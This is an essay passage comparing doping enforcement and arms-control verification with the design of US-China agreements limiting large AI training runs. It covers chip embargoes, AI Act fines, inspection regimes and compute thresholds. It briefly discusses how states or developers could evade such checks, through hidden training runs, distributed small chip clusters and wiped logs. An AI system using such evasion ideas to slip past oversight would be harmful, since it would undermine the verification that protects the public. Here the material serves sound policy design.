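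*State-Sponsored Doping and International State Responsibility* (Shahlaei, 2024) argues that the response to Russia's doping failed because it fell mainly on sports bodies. The state apparatus that organised the doping was never held accountable, and the athletes it cheated had no way to claim compensation. Russia had joined the UNESCO treaty against doping in 2006, so it arguably broke international law, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has no jurisdiction over states. Shahlaei suggests giving CAS that jurisdiction through an arbitration clause or an additional protocol to the treaty.

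### What could an AI agreement withhold?

The IOC and the sports federations could punish Russia because they controlled something it badly wanted, a place at the Games. Nobody controls anything equivalent in AI, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to find something else to withhold.

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold as a penalty, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a cut-off affects only future purchases. Suppose a country has two million chips and would otherwise buy a million more each year. After two years without deliveries, it has half the chips it would have had. That is a serious loss, but the country can still carry out a forbidden run that needs 100,000. The threat is also weaker against a country that makes its own chips or already cannot buy foreign ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, without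 any agreement on AI, so to use chips as an incentive it would first have to sell China more of them and make further deliveries depend on China's conduct.

Restricting market access works better against companies, and the EU already has the legal power to do it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with the fine of at most $100,000 that WADA sought from RUSADA.

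Unlike WADA's rules, the Act requires the Commission to show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Act covers companies that offer models in Europe, and does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. A secret government project with no customers would have no European sales to lose. If a company has already published a model's weights, a withdrawal order cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

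The parties could also respond to a breach by dropping their own limits. If China exceeded a limit on training, the United States would no longer have to respect it, and vice versa. This needs no court and no help from other countries, but it would punish one dangerous training run by allowing another. It would also give a government that already wanted to leave the agreement a reason to exaggerate small breaches. The treaty could limit the response to one run of matching size, or to a fixed period before the original limit returns, but the world would still have two oversized models instead of one.

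### Would sport's rules for states carry over?

The rule that RUSADA must answer for what Russian authorities did would suit an AI treaty better than it suits sport. The government itself would sign the treaty, so the inspectorate would not have to hold it to account through a national agency. Companies would be harder to cover, because international law generally holds a state responsible for private parties only when it directs or controls them, whereas it is responsible for its own organs. A government could say that a developer had acted alone, much as RUSADA blamed people it did not control. The treaty should therefore require each state to ensure that nobody on its territory exceeds the limit, and make the state liable if someone does.

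This would sometimes punish a government that had tried to comply. The 2020 award suggests a way to deal with that. Fault made no difference to whether RUSADA was in breach, but the panel could consider it when choosing the consequences. An AI agreement could likewise set a very light penalty for a state that discovered a hidden training run, stopped it and reported it, and a much heavier one for a state that helped to hide the run. If the penalties were the same, a government that found a violation would have a reason not to report it.

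Treating obstruction as a breach in itself would also work well in AI agreements. An inspector who finds wiped logs may never learn what was in them, just as nobody knows how many Russian athletes escaped punishment because of the deleted data. If she first has to prove that the developer exceeded the limit, the developer can probably avoid a penalty by wiping the logs. The AI Act already allows fines for supplying misleading information and for refusing access to a model, separately from any other violation.

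A rival could abuse such a rule by demanding access to a military site that has nothing to do with AI and reporting the refusal as a breach, or by treating an ordinary disk failure as sabotage. An agreement would therefore need to list the places and records that inspectors may demand to see, and provide a quick way to challenge a demand before a refusal counts as a breach. The standard of proof should also depend on the consequences. "More likely than not" is enough to justify a closer inspection or a pause in a training run. It is too low for cutting off a country's chip supply, because a tribunal that is only 51% sure each time will be wrong in nearly half of such cases.

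Some measures would have to start before the final decision. The rowers' bans ended years before anyone ruled on them, and an AI model could be out of date by the time of a ruling. If a tribunal can take five years, the developer needs to stop using the disputed model during the case. That would be expensive for an innocent developer, so the tribunal should have to decide within weeks whether the pause continues.

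WADA's experience also supports restoring rights only after checking that the state has kept its promises. In September 2018 RUSADA regained its status before WADA had the data, as Russia had insisted. AI offers more room for compromise because chips can be delivered in batches. If a country under sanctions wants 100,000 chips, suppliers could deliver 25,000 after each of four successful inspections. A government that cheated after the first delivery would have gained only 25,000 chips, whereas RUSADA got its full status back at once. Inspectors would still need to be able to visit, and RUSADA's reinstatement is now stalled because they can't.

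### Who could enforce this against the United States or China?

No existing body could reliably enforce a ruling against the United States or China. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, and both have rejected rulings by international tribunals. The United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and China dismissed a 2016 arbitral award on its claims in the South China Sea. An arbitration clause like the one Shahlaei proposes for doping would let a tribunal rule against either country but would not give it the means to enforce the ruling.

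Other countries have some leverage. The EU can fine American companies and restrict their models, although the United States might respond with tariffs. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply chain, so together they could slow down either the United States or China. They would find it much easier to act against China with American support than against the United States, on which several of them depend for their defence. China is unlikely to join a treaty whose penalties work against it but not against the United States.

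That leaves the United States and China as the main enforcers against each other. The United States can withhold chips, China has shown it can restrict rare earth exports, and either can stop observing the limits. A tribunal would still be useful, because other governments would be more willing to join in penalties after a neutral finding than after a rival's accusation. But the tribunal would decide only whether a penalty was justified, and the wronged country would have to be willing to impose it. If both governments preferred to ignore a breach, as they might if both wanted to train larger models, nobody else could force them to act.

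## Is arms control a better guide to AI agreements than sport?

Rival governments have checked each other's compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements mostly look to those treaties rather than to sport, for good reasons.

### Where the doping comparison misleads

Sport can tolerate some undetected doping because thousands of athletes compete, and a doper who escapes this year has to pass more tests next year. An AI agreement might depend on just two countries. Scher and colleagues build their proposed treaty around the United States and China because they think an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If either country secretly trained a far more capable model, there might be no later chance to catch it.

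Harack and colleagues use the theory of repeated games to explain why this matters. Suppose two countries each gain *R* per round while both comply and *P* per round while both race. A country that cheats alone gains *T* per round for *k* rounds, until the other finds out and starts racing too. Let *δ* be the weight a government gives the next round compared with the current one. It does at least as well by complying if

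*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With invented values of *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a government needs at least the following *δ* to keep its word.

| Gain from cheating alone | Discovery after one round | Discovery after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small (*T* = 4) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Large (*T* = 30) | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When cheating brings a large gain, only a very patient government complies, even if discovery is certain. The formula also assumes that the cheated country can still respond, which might not be true if the breach gave the other side a decisive lead.

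Another difference is that AI inspections could expose valuable secrets. The weights of a leading model may be a company's most valuable possession, whereas an athlete's urine sample is of no use to a thief. Governments also have secrets to protect, so it can be hard to tell why one has refused to admit inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security apparatus worked and use that knowledge to attack him.

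The Biological Weapons Convention may be the closest precedent for the problem of commercial secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. The treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

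Sport is also far too slow. The four Russian rowers waited almost twelve years for a ruling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, bases the frequency of its inspections on how long a country would need to build a bomb. It usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. By this rule, even monthly visits would be too rare for AI, because at the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Inspectors would need equipment that monitors the site continuously, such as network taps.

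### How inspectors caught North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late. Fischer (1997) reports in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the North Koreans then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said it was all they had, and that they had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

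The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the extraction. If the declaration was true, the two should have matched each other and the history of the reactor fuel. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that they did not. Discrepancies began to appear in July 1992, two months after inspections started, and the analyses pointed to several extractions.

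Plutonium is useful evidence because its age can be measured. One form, plutonium-241, decays into americium, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was extracted. About 9% of the plutonium-241 decays in two years and nearly 14% in three. Nobody can backdate plutonium the way someone in Moscow could set a server's clock back to 2015.

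North Korea said that the solution from a small, earlier experiment had gone into the waste tank. The inspectors needed to sample more waste to test this claim. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a kind used to store such waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. It refused access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party.

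In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which voted "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in such disorder that the reactor's history became almost impossible to reconstruct.

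The inspectors had established that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* gives a worst-case estimate of 8 to 9 kilograms from this reactor. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon.

The United States then negotiated a freeze of the programme in return for two modern reactors worth about $4 billion. The deal postponed inspection of the two suspect sites, in practice by at least five years. North Korea later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

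*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* treats detection and enforcement as separate functions, and notes that the Security Council can act only after someone has detected a violation. Detection worked well in North Korea, where inspectors found the discrepancy within months, whereas WADA took more than four years to open an inquiry after Stepanov's first warning. Enforcement was weak, and it would probably also be weak against a country much stronger than North Korea that broke an AI agreement.

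The IAEA also had less to prove than the sports authorities did in the Sochi cases, because it did not have to show that North Korea was building a bomb. It reported that North Korea had denied its inspectors access and that the agency could not verify that all the plutonium was in peaceful use. That report is a precedent for treating obstruction of an AI inspection as a breach in itself.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

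Iraq had accepted inspections too, but it pursued nuclear weapons at sites it had not declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspections covered only declared facilities. According to the experts he cites, negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret ones, and that building a complete set of nuclear plants would be too difficult for most countries. Inspectors did not learn how far Iraq had got until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

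Governments responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples at almost any other location in the country. Enrichment scatters tiny particles, which inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

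Baker finds no known major failure of inspections under the Protocol. The older system missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria as well as Iraq. But he describes the Protocol as nearly untested, since Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites, and other governments had tipped them off about at least some of these. There may also be programmes that nobody has found.

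The Iraqi case shows the danger of an AI agreement that covers only declared data centres. Governments strengthened the rules only after a near-disaster, and they had time to do so because Iraq never completed a bomb. They might not have time to fix an AI agreement if its first failure were a successful secret training run.

### Two laboratories for one sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) guards against a dishonest laboratory better than sport does. Its inspectors collect samples themselves, and the inspected country may keep a portion of each. If a sample leaves the country for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the material and adds control samples, some clean and some spiked with chemicals, and the analysts do not know which samples are which.

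The OPCW designates laboratories through regular tests in which they must identify the chemicals in unknown samples without reporting any that are absent. A laboratory that does badly can lose its designation. The Moscow laboratory was tested too, but no other laboratory checked its results on ordinary samples. To hide a result under the OPCW's system, a government would have to corrupt laboratories in at least two countries, without knowing in advance which ones would receive the sample.

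A government can still dispute the results in public. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW answered that its laboratory had put a related chemical into a control sample. Control samples help show whether a laboratory's results can be trusted, but outsiders may misunderstand or deliberately misrepresent them.

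An AI inspectorate could have evaluators from two countries test the same sealed model, preferably at one secure site to avoid sending out extra copies.

The OPCW can also carry out challenge inspections, in which one member requests an inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues note that these can begin within 12 hours of notice and that the accused country cannot refuse. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Even a strong inspection power may be of little use if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

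### What AI researchers take from the treaties

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI training. He thinks the main foreseeable difficulties could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which such rules would affect.

His best evidence is about secrecy. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, although the location and design of the missiles were sensitive. Under a later treaty, New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 monitors from the other side lived nearby and checked vehicles leaving the plant, but did not go inside.

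A data centre should be easier to visit than a missile base, because a person who walks past racks of chips sees almost nothing of what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think this makes inspectors more acceptable, but it also means that a visit alone reveals little about compliance. Software has to check what the chips are computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can read the code and confirm that it reports only the agreed result, whereas a person remembers whatever she sees.

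He points to a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which jointly inspected code ran on private data from more than one organisation. But like MIRI, he doubts that the commercial technology behind such systems could withstand a great power.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* casts more doubt on the comparison. Weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. This is a strong objection to treaties that promise safe models, but a weaker one to treaties that limit chips or electricity, which inspectors can count and measure.

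Arms control also benefits from intelligence services, which sports bodies lack. Baker considers their tips irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites. An accusation from a rival's spies convinces few other governments, but inspectors who follow it up can produce evidence that others accept. Governments sometimes withhold what they know to protect their sources. Intelligence will probably be less conclusive for AI than it was for missiles, because satellite images cannot show what chips are computing.

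Arms control also has political limits. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never accepted significant restraint on an important military technology that had no substitute. States gave up biological weapons partly because some already had nuclear ones. Even a working inspection system can collapse over an unrelated dispute. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

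### Chips, plutonium and pills

The most advanced AI training is easier to detect than doping in one respect, its size. A course of steroids fits in a pocket. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projects that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which he considers possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Chips also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Each type of product covered by the main nuclear export-control group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

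Belfield says his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Harack and colleagues assume both will happen, and note that Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres.

The rules might then have to reach as far as those proposed by Scher and colleagues, who would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a hundred such groups would need only 18 days if they could work together without losing efficiency. Inspectors would have to find a hundred small rooms, which is more like finding dopers than finding a uranium plant.

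Better algorithms create a problem that nuclear inspectors do not have. Critics say that a skilled designer could make a bomb with well under the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of such a minimum for the computing power needed to train an AI model with a given ability. If better algorithms halved that requirement every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years. That is below Scher and colleagues' present limit, so they would allow the limits to change after the treaty takes effect.

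### What doping adds

We can learn much less from arms control about governments that corrupt their own inspectors, because the treaties rarely relied on a country's own inspectors. The IAEA requires countries to keep accounts of their nuclear material, but it sends its own staff to check them and analyses its own samples. North Korea could block the inspectors and hide buildings from them, but it could not order the IAEA's analysts to report that the plutonium matched what the country had declared.

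AI governance currently looks more like sport than arms control, because it depends largely on national authorities and institutes. If a treaty builds on these bodies because they already exist, it will have the same weakness that Russia exploited. McLaren's reports show in unusual detail how Russia did this, including emails in which an official chose which positive tests to hide.

Much of the evidence has also survived a challenge from the other side. In the 2020 case, RUSADA had its own experts and lawyers, and the arbitrators explained in writing why they rejected its account of the altered data. The public seldom gets this much detail about arms control violations, because much of the evidence comes from intelligence services that will not reveal their methods.

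Most of the evidence comes from Russia, and from officials who were protecting medals. A government protecting a military advantage would probably spend more and leave fewer emails behind. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of what a government might try than of how easily anyone would catch it.

### Choosing between the comparisons

Arms control is the better guide to the overall design of an agreement between the United States and China. It offers tested ways to give rivals access to sensitive sites, and a sensible rule for how often to inspect. The experience in Iraq shows why the agreement must cover undeclared sites, and the OPCW's practice shows how to avoid depending on one laboratory. Doping scandals are more useful for understanding what can go wrong inside each country, where officials may control the testers and the records.

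Sport is also better at keeping rules up to date. WADA revises its list of banned substances every year without renegotiating the Code. Nuclear inspectors have adopted some new techniques by majority vote, but Baker found that wider inspection powers, which national legislatures had to approve, took years longer, and many countries still have not accepted them. If lowering an AI agreement's compute limit required the US Senate's consent each time, the limit would soon be far too high.
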